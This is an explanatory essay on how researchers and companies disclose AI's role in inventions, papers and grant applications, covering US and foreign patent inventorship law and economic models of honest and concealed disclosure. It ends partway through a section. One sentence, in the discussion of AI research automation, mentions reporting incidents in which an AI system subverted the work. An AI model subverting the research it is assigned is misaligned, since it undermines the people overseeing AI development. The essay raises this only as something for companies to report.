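# Getting honest disclosure of AI's role in research and development

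## What is an honest account of AI's part in research?

Disclosure of AI use in research means telling a patent office, journal, funder or government which parts of the research an artificial intelligence (AI) system did and which parts people did. For most of the history of science the question hardly came up, because nobody doubted that scientists who used microscopes, calculators and databases had the ideas themselves. AI systems now propose drug molecules, draft papers and grant applications, and write much of the code at some of the companies that build them, so the institutions that reward research have begun to require statements about AI's share. The people who make these statements usually know better than anyone else what the AI did, and they often stand to lose by reporting it accurately.

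### One molecule, four statements

Suppose a chemist wants a compound that blocks a protein involved in a lung disease. An AI model generates several hundred candidate structures. The chemist picks one, makes it and tests it, and it works.

Real projects look much like this. *AI Is Inventing Molecules* (Goldstein and Holman, 2026) describes how the company Insilico Medicine used AI to find both a protein to target in a scarring disease of the lungs and a molecule that targets it, rentosertib. Human researchers directed the search, then synthesized and tested the structures the AI produced. In another case, a team used AI to generate nearly thirty million possible antibiotics and ended up with 22 to make and test. One of them, DN1, worked well against the bacterium *Staphylococcus aureus*. Nobody on the team knew DN1's structure before the model produced it.

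The chemist may owe a statement about such a project to several different readers. For a US patent, section 115 of *Title 35* of the U.S. Code requires each inventor to sign an oath or declaration. The signer states that he or she believes himself or herself to be an original inventor of what the patent claims, and acknowledges that a willful false statement can bring a fine or up to five years in prison. The statute does not require the signer to mention AI. AI matters only indirectly, because US law counts people as inventors only if they took part in conception, which means forming in the mind a definite and permanent idea of the complete invention. A chemist who took no part in conception cannot truthfully sign.

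When the chemist publishes, the journal expects a separate account of how AI was used. Under *Use of AI by Authors*, a rule of the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE), journals should require authors to disclose at submission whether they used AI to produce the work. Authors who did should explain how in both the cover letter and the paper.

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds biomedical research, announced in *Supporting Fairness and Originality in NIH Research Applications* (2025) that it would not accept an application as the applicant's original idea if AI had substantially developed all or any section of it. Universities have to turn this rule into a statement that a person can sign. Under the University of California, San Francisco's *NOT-OD-25-132 AI and Submission Limits Guidance for NIH Applications*, the lead investigator certifies that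 the application is "my own original ideas and is not substantially developed by AI".

A fourth kind of statement is needed when the researcher is an AI company using its models to help build their successors, which is called AI research automation. The work is divided as it was for the drug molecule, with a model proposing a change to the training code and an engineer picking and testing it. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, describe what a report on this could include, such as how researchers spend their time, how often the company relies on AI for high-stakes decisions, how it divides its computing power, and any incidents in which an AI system subverted the work. They think no single metric is enough.

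### From search aid to working alone

The World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), a United Nations agency, distinguishes five situations in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Inventorship* (2026). They apply to the chemist as follows.

1. Human-only invention: the chemist designs the molecule without AI.
2. Human invention, assisted by AI: the AI gathers data on existing drugs and their side effects, and the chemist works out a new molecule from the data.
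3. Joint human-AI invention: the chemist and the AI both contribute substantially to the idea of the molecule.
4. AI invention, assisted by a human: the AI arrives at the molecule, and the chemist only names the problem or runs routine experiments.
5. AI-only invention: the AI does everything, without even a start signal from a human.

An AI-assisted invention is one that a human conceived with AI's help, as in the second situation. An AI-generated invention is one whose inventive idea came from an AI system and not from any human, as in the last two. A joint invention fits neither term, which is awkward because many chemists probably work in roughly that way. A chemist who uses the model's structure unchanged is close to assisting an AI invention, while one who sees that the structure will bind to the wrong proteins and redesigns it has a much better claim to being an inventor.

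The US patent office's *Developing a Therapeutic Compound for Treating Cancer*, an example written for guidance it has since rescinded, describes a professor who takes the six best compounds from an AI's ranking of about 20,000. She and a junior colleague then alter the leading one so that it binds more selectively. The office counted both as inventors, but not the AI specialist who fed in the data and sorted the results, or the data scientist who had trained the model for general use. Four people were involved, and it isn't obvious that any one of them could have given a full account of where the compound came from.

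WIPO called AI-only invention "merely of theoretical interest" in the 2023 edition of its paper and left the remark unchanged in later updates. The remark relies on a very strict definition of AI-only. Goldstein and Holman describe a 2026 system from Tencent, the Chinese technology company, that reportedly proposed enzyme sequences, tested them and improved them in a loop until it had an enzyme that stayed active at about 85 degrees Celsius. If somebody at Tencent started the loop, the enzyme is not an AI-only invention in WIPO's sense. By that standard, there could still be almost no AI-only inventions however capable the systems become, and the hard cases will be those where a human did a little.

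Researchers who study automated science have their own classifications, which disagree. King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, sorts systems into four overlapping classes, from tools that only make predictions to integrated systems that form, test and revise hypotheses. Two other surveys use scales from 0 to 4 but rate The AI Scientist, a 2024 system that went from research idea through code and analysis to a written paper, differently. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) puts it at level 4, for systems that feed their results back into the next step. *AutoResearch AI* (2026) lists it under level 2, because humans still have the authority to verify and accept its findings. Readers would therefore learn very little from a company that reported "level 4" without naming the scale.

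*ZGCM-1* (2026), a paper on an open AI model for mathematics, reaches a more usable conclusion, that autonomy is better described task by task than with one level for the whole workflow. Contributors placed tasks from level 2 to level 4 on a five-level scale, with more room for AI to act alone in operational work than in design. For the chemist, describing autonomy by task would mean separate entries for the literature search, the structures, the selection and the tests.

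### Why "how much" has no single unit

Even a task-by-task account leaves open whether to measure AI's part by text, labor or ideas. Text is easy to count but tells a reader little, because a chatbot may have written every sentence about a molecule that a human designed, or none of the paper about DN1, which an AI designed. People did the slow laboratory work on DN1, so the AI's share looks smaller when measured by labor. It looks large when measured by ideas, although people defined the problem and set the criteria.

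An honest account should also cover what would have happened without the AI. Goldstein and Holman discuss a patient with idiopathic multicentric Castleman's disease, a rare disease of the lymph nodes, who went into long-term remission on adalimumab, a drug already approved for other conditions. An AI had ranked it first among roughly 24,000 approved products, a number they stress. But human researchers had separately identified a signaling molecule called TNF as the target, and only a handful of approved drugs block TNF. A physician who knew that might have chosen adalimumab or a similar drug without the AI. So the AI may have changed the outcome only slightly, even though it identified the drug.

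The spread can be wide even when everyone starts from the same figure. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, took a number published by the AI company Anthropic: its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Suppose researchers used to spend half their time on code and AI helps with nothing else. In a standard economic model their total output then rises by the square root of eight, about 2.8 times. Progress in AI also depends on computing power, which faster coding does not supply. If labor gets a weight of 0.55, the overall speed-up is 2.83 to the power 0.55, or about 1.8. "Eight times", "nearly three times" and "not quite double" could all be honest descriptions of one company in one quarter. (Kwa's central estimate for researcher output is lower, around 2.5, and others at METR disagree with the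 modeling.)

Readers mix these units up. A post that circulated in 2026 announced that 80 percent of Anthropic's engineers had "moved to agents", but State of AI's *No, 80% of Anthropic's Engineers Haven't Moved to Agents* pointed out that the real figure described merged code, not people. Some AI work also replaces no human work. When Anthropic studied its own staff, it found that 27 percent of the work they did with its model Claude was on tasks nobody would otherwise have done. Someone counting hours could easily credit the AI with saving labor on those tasks, though it saved none.

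### Who wants to know

The right unit depends on who is asking. Courts, rival firms and investors care about ideas, because a patent's validity can depend on who had them. Goldstein and Holman argue that if the named humans never had the complete idea, the patent names the wrong inventors, and the owner may be unable to correct it because the law doesn't let anyone add the AI as an inventor. They are patent lawyers campaigning to change the statute, and their argument is a warning rather than a record of patents already lost this way. Still, anyone about to pay for clinical trials of the chemist's molecule would want to know whether the patent's named inventors had the complete idea.

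Castellacci, Ciarli and colleagues (2026) point out in *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* that hiring and grant decisions are partly predictions. If a committee thinking of hiring the chemist cannot separate the chemist's contribution from the AI's, past papers are a weaker guide to what the chemist will do next. Castellacci and colleagues only partly accept the reply that a good result is good however someone produced it, since universities also give people credit for results, which is a separate job from judging them.

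Readers of a paper mostly need to know which steps to check. Castellacci and colleagues cite an audit of 2.5 million biomedical papers in which made-up references became about ten times as common in roughly two years. In 2023 there was one for every 2,828 papers, and by early 2026 there was one for every 277.

Governments want warning if AI is speeding up the research that produces better AI, because dangerous capabilities could then arrive before the safeguards and laws meant to contain them. Chan and colleagues want data on how fast this is happening and whether human oversight is keeping up, and they suggest companies could report the sensitive parts confidentially. Even a truthful inventor's declaration would be useless for this purpose.

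### Lies, omissions, vague statements and mistakes

A chemist who signs the inventor's declaration knowing that someone or something else came up with the idea is lying. *Helpful Reminders to Ensure Integrity of NIH-Supported Research When Using Artificial Intelligence* (NIH, 2026) gives another example of a lie, in which a researcher generates data with AI and claims to have obtained it another way. Lies like these should be detected and punished.

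An omission is harder to judge, because it breaks a rule only where disclosure is required. Under the medical editors' rule, leaving out AI use may require a correction and in some circumstances may count as misconduct. Patent law is different. WIPO notes that people can make and use a new compound without the AI system that helped to create it, so the application may not have to describe that system. The chemist's patent application could therefore leave the AI out and still satisfy this part of the law. If an authority wants the information, the obvious remedy is to ask for it.

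Disclosures are often vague because the question is vague. NIH's 2025 notice does not define "substantially developed by AI". If a chatbot drafted the chemist's methods section and the chemist rewrote half of it, careful people would disagree about whether to sign the certification. The standard for inventorship is also unclear. The law firm Cooley (2026) reads the current US guidance as requiring more than accepting an AI's output, while a commentary on Mondaq suggests that choosing one promising compound from the output could now be enough. A definition would help people decide what to write, while heavier penalties would only frighten them. METR (2026) similarly recommends that AI companies surveying their staff about productivity carefully define what the survey is meant to estimate.

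People also misjudge AI's part in their work in good faith. In an early-2025 experiment by METR, software developers thought AI had made them about 20 percent faster when it had made them about 20 percent slower. Penalties would not have improved their estimates, but timing the work might have. Honest mistakes call for better measurement and an easy way to correct the record. US patent law makes correction easy. Signers can correct a declaration at any time, and since September 2012 applicants who correct a wrongly named inventor no longer have to show that the error arose without deceptive intention.

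There is no clean line between a lie and a mistake. NIH's test for misconduct covers people who act "intentionally, knowingly, or recklessly", and recklessness falls somewhere between the two. A chemist who pastes in AI-supplied references without checking that they exist may be reckless even while sincerely believing that they are all real.

### Self-reports and what they cost

All four statements are self-reports, meaning that they come from the person or company whose conduct is in question. In a third-party report, somebody else sends the authority a record of the same fact, and the authority can compare the two. If the chemist rented the molecule-generating model from a software firm, the firm might hold logs of which structures the model produced and when, and a patent office that received those logs could check the declaration against them. Outside criticism of a self-report is valuable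 too, but it is weaker because it does not supply a second record of what the AI did. For example, METR (2026) reviewed the material on automated research in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and judged that the evidence did not adequately support the conclusion, partly because of the size and framing of a staff survey.

The disclosure penalty is what someone loses by admitting the AI's role. The chemist might lose the patent, the grant or some of the reader's respect. Castellacci and colleagues cite a finding that revealing AI assistance lowers a manuscript's perceived quality by 0.32 points on a five-point scale. A company that promotes its drug-designing AI to investors instead has reason to exaggerate the AI's role. It may be tempted to tell the patent office that a molecule was its chemist's idea and tell its shareholders that the same molecule was the AI's.

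## Why do patent applicants have a reason to leave the AI out?

A US patent needs a human inventor, so a chemist who tells the patent office that an AI came up with the molecule may lose the patent. The limit on AI involvement depends mainly on the legal definition of conception, which the courts settled long before anyone used AI to design drugs.

### Conception, from AZT to DABUS

The Federal Circuit, the US appeals court for patent cases, gave the usual definition of conception in *Burroughs Wellcome v. Barr Laboratories* (1994). The inventor's "definite and permanent idea" must be a particular solution, not just a goal or a research plan, and it must be clear enough that someone with ordinary skill could carry it out without extensive research.

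That case concerned AZT, an early drug against HIV. Scientists at Burroughs Wellcome had the idea of treating HIV with it, and NIH researchers then tested it and found that it worked against the virus. The court held that the company's scientists had conceived the invention before the tests, even though they did not know whether it would work. The NIH researchers were not inventors, because they had only confirmed somebody else's idea. This is a problem for a chemist who names a target protein, gets a structure from an AI model and tests it, because the chemist's role looks a lot like NIH's.

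The comparison isn't exact, though, since NIH was confirming an idea other people already had. In *MacMillan v. Moffett* (1970), a researcher who screened compounds and confirmed that one was active lost to Moffett, who had thought of its structure earlier. In *Bergendahl v. Sasai* (2016), nobody had conceived the active compound beforehand, and the patent office's board counted the researcher who picked it out from several as its inventor. If conception can only happen in a human mind, nobody has conceived the AI's molecule before the chemist sees it, so the chemist could be in the same position as the researcher in *Bergendahl*.

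Stephen Thaler, a computer scientist, tried to avoid the problem by naming his AI system, DABUS, as the inventor on two applications. The *Cardozo Law Review*'s article *Thaler v. Vidal* describes DABUS as a "Creativity Machine" that generated both inventions without human help. The patent office refused the applications in 2020, and the Federal Circuit agreed in 2022, because the Patent Act defines an inventor as an "individual", which ordinarily means a human being. The court did not decide whether people can patent what they invent with an AI's help.

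Thaler says he was telling the truth, and he lost because of it. If he had named himself as the inventor, the patent office would probably have believed him, since it generally presumes that applicants have named the right people.

### How the 2024 guidance applied to the chemist

The US Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) first tried to say how much a human must contribute in February 2024. Under the USPTO's *Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions* (2024), examiners were to use the Pannu factors, a test that the Federal Circuit had laid down in 1998 for people who invent something together. Each inventor must

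1. contribute in some significant manner to conceiving the invention or reducing it to practice, which means making it work;
2. contribute something that is "not insignificant in quality" when measured against the whole invention; and
3. do more than explain well-known ideas to the real inventors.

A person who fails any one of these conditions does not qualify as an inventor. The office now applied the test even to someone working alone with an AI. It added that people do not become inventors merely by giving a problem to an AI, by owning or overseeing the system, or, in most cases, by recognizing that its output is useful. Someone might qualify by writing a prompt to draw out a particular solution, changing the output significantly, or training the model for that specific problem.

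Examiners were to check whether a human had contributed significantly to each claim, a numbered statement of what the patent covers. If no human had, the applicant had to cancel or amend the claim.

The office also told applicants that their duty of candor, which requires them to deal honestly with the office, could extend to the AI's role. Material information could include evidence that an AI had made a named inventor's supposed contribution. But the office said in the same passage that applicants would rarely need to submit anything about inventorship. It suggested that patent lawyers ask their clients whether and how they had used AI. Examiners could also demand information if they had a reasonable basis for doubting that the right inventors were named.

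An examiner would probably struggle to find such a basis. A molecule's structure doesn't show who thought of it, and the application may not have to mention the AI system. For the claim to fail on this ground, the chemist would usually have to volunteer the AI's role.

### What changed in November 2025

The USPTO's *Revised Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions* (2025) rescinds the earlier document entirely. The office now treats AI systems as tools, comparable to laboratory equipment or research databases, even if they "generate ideas". The Pannu factors apply only between humans. A chemist working alone with an AI is the inventor if the chemist conceived the molecule under the *Burroughs Wellcome* test.

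The patent office still presumes that applicants have named the right inventors. It tells examiners to reject any application that lists an AI as an inventor, but gives no matching instruction for an application that lists a human who conceived nothing. It also does not mention a duty to report AI use.

The general duty of candor still applies, and courts can punish people who deliberately deceive the patent office. Akopyan's *Not Every AI Output Belongs in an IDS* (2026) explains that an exchange with an AI can create a duty to disclose because of the information the applicant receives, not because AI was involved. (An IDS is the form on which applicants list such information.) According to Chambers' *Life Sciences and Pharma IP 2026* (2026), the reversal effectively ends disputes over examiners rejecting claims for too little human contribution.

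Here is roughly how different versions of the chemist would fare under the two documents.

| What the chemist did | February 2024 | November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Asked for a molecule that blocks the protein and took the top result | Probably not an inventor | Unclear: the request was only a goal, but the chemist can now describe the molecule exactly |
| Wrote a detailed prompt to draw out a particular kind of structure | Possibly an inventor | Depends on how complete the chemist's idea was |
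| Made and tested the AI's molecule unchanged | Usually not an inventor, though a successful experiment sometimes counts | Unclear: no special rule for testing |
| Redesigned the AI's molecule so that it binds better | Probably an inventor | Probably an inventor |

The "sometimes" in the third row comes from an older doctrine for unpredictable fields. Chemists may be unable to form a definite idea of a compound until they have made it, so conception and the successful experiment can happen at the same time.

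The newer test may be stricter in one respect, although it sounds more generous. Suppose the chemist designed half of the molecule and the model designed the rest. In 2024 a significant share was enough. In 2025 the test became whether the person "possessed knowledge of all the limitations of the claimed invention", meaning every element of the claim. The chemist fails if the whole idea has to start with them, but if they may learn the model's half by reading it off the screen, almost anyone who understands the output passes. Lawyers already disagree about how much a person must add to an AI's output. IPWatchdog's *Correcting the Uncorrectable* (2026) also points out that the guidance is examination policy, which a later administration can change and which does not settle what the statute means.

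An applicant who volunteers that the model supplied half the molecule gains nothing at the patent office, because the examiner would have presumed the chemist to be the inventor anyway. But the admission stays on file, and years later a rival can show it to a judge who does not have to follow the guidance. Full disclosure is safe only when the chemist's contribution was clearly large enough to count as inventorship, as in the last row of the table.

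### The "structural trap"

The two patent lawyers who collected the cases of DN1 and rentosertib think even honest applicants who did a good deal of the inventing could face a "structural trap". If the AI contributed something that would have made a human colleague a co-inventor, they argue, the chemist's own conception was incomplete. After *Thaler*, the applicant cannot correct the mistake by naming the AI as an inventor, so the patent is invalid.

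In April 2026, the Federal Circuit's *Fortress Iron, LP v. Digger Specialties, Inc* (2026) made the final step, from a permanent mistake to an invalid patent, much firmer. The owner of Fortress had the idea of selling a vertical cable railing as a ready-made panel, and an employee sketched a design. The prototype's cables rotated when tightened. Alfonso Lin and Hua-Ping Huang, who worked for a Chinese quality-control company, suggested changes that fixed this. Fortress got two patents that named only its owner and its employee as inventors.

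In 2021 Fortress sued Digger, a competitor, for infringement. During the lawsuit Digger learned what Lin and Huang had contributed, and Fortress conceded that both were coinventors. Fortress found Lin and added him as an inventor, but it could not find Huang, who had left his job in 2016 without giving contact details.

Under section 256 of the patent statute, a court can correct the list of inventors only after notice and a hearing for "all parties concerned". The judges held that an omitted coinventor is such a party, so they could not order a correction without Huang. The section also protects a patent from a mistaken list of inventors "if it can be corrected". The judges concluded that a patent is invalid if its list cannot be corrected, which made both patents invalid. The Federal Circuit rejected Fortress's argument that naming one true inventor should be enough, because it read "whoever"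 in the statute to mean all of the inventors.

The judges did not find that Fortress had meant to deceive anyone, and they did not need to. They did not discuss AI, and cited *Thaler* only for the rule that inventors must sign an oath or declaration, so everything *Fortress Iron* means for AI is inference by lawyers. Crowell & Moring's *Who Invented That?* (2026), a law firm alert, considers a patent that names humans as the inventors of something an AI turns out to have conceived entirely. The firm sees no permissible inventor to substitute, and apparently no way to save the patent. It advises companies accused of infringement to investigate AI use as a possible defense.

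The law firm Nixon Peabody goes further, according to the Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒's *AI時代發明權歸屬陷挑戰 美專利局新指導法院不買單* (2026). It warns that one claim without a human inventor could invalidate the whole patent, including claims that humans did conceive. The *Fortress Iron* opinion doesn't establish this, because the judges didn't consider a patent with some sound claims and some unsound ones. If the firm is right, though, admitting the AI's role in even a minor claim would put the whole patent at risk.

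*When AI drives discovery* (Kim, 2026) describes a hypothetical company that sells an approved peptide drug. An AI designed the peptide, identified the disease to treat and specified the tests, and the staff carried out its instructions. A generic manufacturer sues, arguing that no human invented the peptide and that the company misled the patent office by naming its founders as inventors. The drug's regulatory exclusivity, a separate protection from generic competition, runs out in about a year, while the patent could keep generics away for another decade. Founders in this position might lose those extra years of protection if they answered accurately when asked who invented the drug.

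### Does calling AI a tool solve the problem?

*If AI Can Be Rightfully Named as a Joint Inventor*, an article from another patent law firm, Volpe Koenig, accepts that the trap would follow if AI could invent, and treats this as a reason to say that it can't. Companies use software throughout their research, so if software could be a co-inventor, challengers could attack many existing patents for leaving it out, and nobody could fix those patents. The firm concludes that the only coherent course under the current statute is to treat AI as a tool and the people who form the idea as the inventors.

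This argument is fairly convincing for joint work. The statute required Fortress to name Huang, a person, but it does not require applicants to name an AI, so a patent that leaves one out omits no inventor. The USPTO took the same view in 2024, when it wrote that inventorship is not improper merely because an AI cannot be listed. It required a significant human contribution but did not require the AI's contribution to be small.

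The tool doctrine helps much less when people contributed almost nothing. If the AI is only a tool, it did not invent the molecule, but a court must still find a person who did. A laboratory doesn't conceive whatever its sequencing machine finds just by owning the machine. Judges may not be persuaded by the argument from consequences either. In *Fortress Iron* they enforced the statute's wording even though a company lost two patents because it could not find one man.

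Courts presume that a patent is valid, which also protects patent owners, especially those who keep quiet about AI's role. A challenger has to prove invalidity by clear and convincing evidence. IPWatchdog notes that if the record is too thin to show who conceived the invention, a challenger can't use it to prove that a named inventor didn't. A chemist whose files contain only the finished molecule may therefore be safer than a colleague who recorded that an AI model proposed it.

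But the same article warns that contributors tend to come to light once a lawsuit begins, as Lin and Huang did, and that the presumption doesn't help in licensing talks, where the owner has to show who invented what. Atamewan (2026), in *Valuing What the Machine Helped Build*, argues that valuations of AI-assisted inventions should include a discount for doubt about who invented them. If buyers do that, a vague account of who had the idea will cost the owner money even if no one ever sues. For now, an applicant has to weigh a possible discount for vagueness against the possible loss of the whole patent.

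### Who checks the name in Europe, the UK and China?

Other countries also require inventors to be human. *Mapping the global borderlines of AI-assisted inventions* (Singh, Sareen and Joshi) describes the requirement in the US, the EU and India, and Kim notes that doubts about inventorship leave a company's patents vulnerable worldwide. But the patent offices in these places do little to check whether a named human really had the idea.

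The European Patent Office turned Thaler down in decision J 8/20. But under Rule 19 of the regulations to the European Patent Convention, the office does not verify whether an applicant has named the right inventor. The appeal board in J 8/20 also said it knew of no case law preventing the user or owner of a device from naming himself as the inventor. An applicant could easily take that as a suggestion to name himself and leave the AI out.

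When Thaler lost in the UK Supreme Court in 2023, the judges stressed that he had never claimed to be the inventor himself and to have used DABUS as a highly sophisticated tool. They said the result might well have been different if he had. The UK office ordinarily accepts the applicant's statement about who the inventor is unless somebody disputes it. UK law is also milder than US law after a patent is granted, because only a person with a better right to the patent can ask for its revocation on the ground that the owner was not entitled to it. A generic manufacturer has no such right, so it probably couldn't use the AI's role to challenge the patent, as it might in the US.

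In China, too, only natural persons can be inventors, and the legal definition requires a creative contribution to the invention's substantive features. China's examination guidelines have long told examiners not to investigate whether the people named on the form meet that definition.

South Africa is the exception. In 2021 it granted Thaler a patent that names DABUS as the inventor, but it registers patents without examining their substance.

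### Claiming the human part

An applicant who wants to be truthful and still get a patent can claim something researchers developed from the AI's output. Kim advises companies not to rely on the raw output. Researchers could attach a fatty acid to the AI's peptide so that it lasts longer in the body, change parts of it to make it more stable, or work out doses and combinations with other drugs. On this view, the modification doesn't have to be inventive by itself, because the AI's peptide can make the new molecule novel and non-obvious, and the person who changed it counts as the inventor.

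This may work, depending on how "the invention" is defined. *The Inventorship Fallacy* (Motomura, 2025), a study of the Federal Circuit's inventorship decisions, finds that the court has never explicitly defined it and has implied several inconsistent definitions. If the invention is everything in the claim, the chemist who added the fatty acid helped to invent it. If it is only the part that made the claim patentable, which came from the AI, the chemist faces the original problem again. Motomura adds that the second approach needs information that is rarely available, which may be one reason why weak inventorship statements survive.

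Kim acknowledges that even if the strategy succeeds, the original peptide remains unpatentable, the resulting protection is narrower, and adding human work can slow the project. A competitor might be able to sell the unmodified peptide. The strategy also gives companies a reason to add human steps that the science doesn't need, or to describe routine ones as decisive.

### Keeping the molecule secret

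The other honest option is to forgo a patent and keep the invention as a trade secret, which requires no inventor's declaration. *AI-Generated Inventions*, advice to applicants from the law firm Fox Rothschild, suggests considering secrecy when human conception is hard to establish. According to 商傳媒, Nixon Peabody gives similar advice but warns that using public AI tools can weaken trade-secret protection.

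The value of secrecy depends on what the company sells. Secrecy can work well for an AI model, its training data, a list of failed candidates or a manufacturing method, because customers never see them. A patent on any of these would expire after about twenty years, while secrecy protects them until they become known.

Secrecy is worth much less for the chemist's molecule. The company has to describe the drug to regulators to get it approved, and once it is on sale, any competent laboratory can buy it and work out the structure, which trade-secret law allows. Without a patent, the company would still have regulatory exclusivity, which generally lasts five years in the US for a new small-molecule drug. In Kim's example, that exclusivity was about to end when the patent still had roughly a decade to run, so relying on exclusivity alone would mean giving up most of the remaining protected sales.

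The public also loses when a company keeps an invention secret, because other researchers cannot learn how to make it from a patent application. Despite the secrecy, a rival with a similar model could independently find the same molecule before the drug goes on sale, name one of its own chemists as the inventor and apply for the patent.

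## When does telling the truth pay?

A chemist deciding whether to admit the AI's role has to weigh a fairly certain loss from admitting it against a less likely but larger loss from being caught hiding it. Economists have studied similar choices since the early 1980s, mostly in cases where sellers know more about their goods than buyers do. A much simplified model is enough to show what an authority can change.

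### A model of hiding and telling

Suppose a patent is worth H to a chemist who hides the AI's role and gets away with it. With probability p somebody finds out, and the chemist then loses the patent and pays a sanction S. A chemist who tells the truth ends up with T, which might be the value of a narrower patent or of a trade secret. Leaving conscience aside, hiding pays when

(1 − p)H − pS > T.

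Honesty becomes the better choice when the chance of detection reaches (H − T) / (H + S). The table shows this threshold when H is 100. The numbers are illustrative, not estimates for any real patent.

| What the truth leaves the reporter | Detection needed with no sanction | Detection needed with a sanction of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| T = 20 | 80% | about 53% |
| T = 70 | 30% | 20% |

An authority can therefore make honesty more attractive by detecting more hiding, imposing larger sanctions, or shrinking the disclosure penalty, which is H − T in this model. In the table, raising T from 20 to 70 helps more than adding a sanction of 50, though both changes are worth 50 to the person affected, because every honest reporter gets the higher T while only hiders who are caught are sanctioned.

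Sanctions also become impractically large when detection is rare. If the authority finds only one hider in ten and T is 20, the sanction has to be 700, which is seven times the value of the patent. A small company could not pay that. At the same detection rate, a sanction of 200 is enough when T is 70.

Fang and Lee (2025), in *What Shapes Writers' Decisions to Disclose AI Use?*, drew on research in psychology and human-AI interaction to identify much the same factors, including how easily readers can detect AI, the penalty for a false claim, and the harm writers expect from disclosing. They note that writers who think nobody can detect their AI use may hide it despite strong penalties, as the formula predicts when p is close to zero. They also list factors the model omits, such as whether other people disclose and how much a writer values openness. They had not yet measured how much each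 factor matters.

Detection is hard to improve. *When Is Self-Disclosure Optimal?* (Wu, Zhang and Mehra, 2026) cites evidence that the best detectors of AI-generated content are often less than 80 percent accurate. Accuracy also depends on how often a detector wrongly flags human work, so it differs from p, the chance that AI use is detected. Even a perfect detector of AI-written text would not show a patent office whether a person or an AI designed a molecule.

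Whether disclosure benefits the reporter also depends on what they have to admit. *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (2026) found no sign that AI systems reviewing papers penalized authors for disclosing AI assistance. Some penalized a statement that an AI agent had run the experiments under the authors' review, and all penalized a statement that AI had done all the work. If human readers react similarly, the people who relied on AI most have the strongest reason to hide it.

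The best mix of levers may change as AI improves. Wu and colleagues modeled an online platform that can require creators to label AI-generated content, with imperfect detection, penalties for concealment and viewers who value labeled work less. A labeling rule was best for the platform only when AI's quality and cost savings were both intermediate. When AI content is poor, the rule mostly discourages creators from using AI and doesn't improve their work. When AI content is very good, the rule suppresses work that viewers would have valued. As AI improves, the platform's best policy moves from strict deterrence to partial screening and eventually to no enforcement. But the model assumes that the platform is maximizing profit. A patent office or a government that needs to know what AI did still needs disclosure when AI is very good.

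### Could readers just assume the worst?

According to a well-known argument, no authority needs to require disclosure. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagined a seller of boxes of apples who may leave a box unlabeled but may not lie. A buyer who sees no label should conclude that the box is empty, because a seller with even three apples would have written "at least three". Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, proved a similar result for a salesman who can conceal facts but can't misreport them. Economists call this result "unraveling".

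Suppose five companies each want to license out a molecule. AI did 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100 percent of the inventive work on these molecules, and buyers who knew this would pay 100, 75, 50, 25 and 0, respectively. If nobody discloses AI's share, buyers offer every company the average, 50.

The companies with AI shares of 0 and 25 percent can do better by disclosing, so they do. The three silent molecules are now worth 25 on average, and the 50 percent company discloses to get its 50. That leaves two, worth 12.5 on average, so the 75 percent company discloses too. Only the all-AI company is still silent, and everyone knows why. (Smith, in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, tells the same story about students deciding whether to reveal their grades.)

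Unraveling doesn't seem to have happened with AI in research. Castellacci and colleagues cite a finding that language model use is disclosed in only 1.5 percent of medical manuscripts. They argue that voluntary norms can't fix this, because the author bears the downsides of disclosure while the research system as a whole gets the benefits.

The argument fails partly because readers can't verify the claims. Grossman contrasted a box of apples, which anyone can count after buying it, with a doctor's claim to be the best in the world at treating ulcers, which is too vague for patients to check. The claim that AI did a quarter of the inventing is also too vague, since the share depends on whether one counts text, labor or ideas. The all-AI company can therefore claim an AI share of zero as easily as the all-human one, so buyers have to ignore the claims and pay every company 50.

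When buyers can't check a seller's claim, Grossman's remedy is a warranty tied to something they can observe. For example, a company could promise to refund the license fee if a court invalidates the patent for naming the wrong inventors. In his model, though, good and bad sellers all end up offering a full warranty, because buyers would distrust anything less. The warranty protects buyers, but they can't use it to tell which sellers are good. That may be enough for a licensee, but it doesn't help a government that wants to know how quickly AI is taking over research.

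Even accurate claims can mislead if the reporter chooses which ones to disclose. Milgrom acknowledged that his main result assumes an extreme form of verification, in which the buyer can check even the statement "I have reported everything I know". He also analyzed buyers who can absorb only a few of the facts, and found that the salesman can then report just the most favorable ones. A company with twenty measures of its AI use could publish accurate figures for only the three that make it look best.

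Smith explains that a cost of disclosing also stops the unraveling. If assembling the records costs 15, the company with a 75 percent AI share would net only 10 by disclosing, but gets 12.5 by staying silent alongside the all-AI company. The cost could be far higher for a company that regards its research methods as trade secrets.

### When silence might mean nothing

Unraveling also requires readers to know that the silent party has something to report. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold information even when releasing it would not hurt future earnings. One answer is that investors can't tell whether a silent manager is hiding bad news or has no news.

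The effect appears if we add five companies that kept no records and don't know what their AI contributed, and whose molecules are worth 50 on average. They stay silent because they have nothing to report, so the companies with AI shares of 75 and 100 percent can now hide among them. The seven silent companies' molecules are worth about 39 on average, which is more than either hider would get by telling the truth. The company with a 50 percent share still discloses. The five companies without records lose about 11 each, and their loss is in effect the hiders' gain.

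Researchers who never used AI are in a similar position if they can't prove it. *AI and the research assistant* (2026), a study of economics working papers, treats disclosure as a choice authors make after finishing the work and notes that a missing statement does not prove that they worked without AI.

Outside records can help here even if they reveal little about what the AI did. Dye found in *Investor Sophistication and Voluntary Disclosures* that companies disclose more bad news when investors are more likely to know whether the company has any information. If buyers learned which of the ten companies had kept logs, silence from a company with logs would look suspicious again. A bill showing that the chemist rented a molecule-generating model could work in the same way, by giving buyers a reason to ask who designed the molecule, even though the bill wouldn't answer that question.

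### Why a lower penalty for honesty can be cheap

Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, showed why reducing the disclosure penalty need not mean going easy on people who broke the rules. They studied the kind of harmful acts that environmental and safety rules cover, where an authority catches only some of the people responsible.

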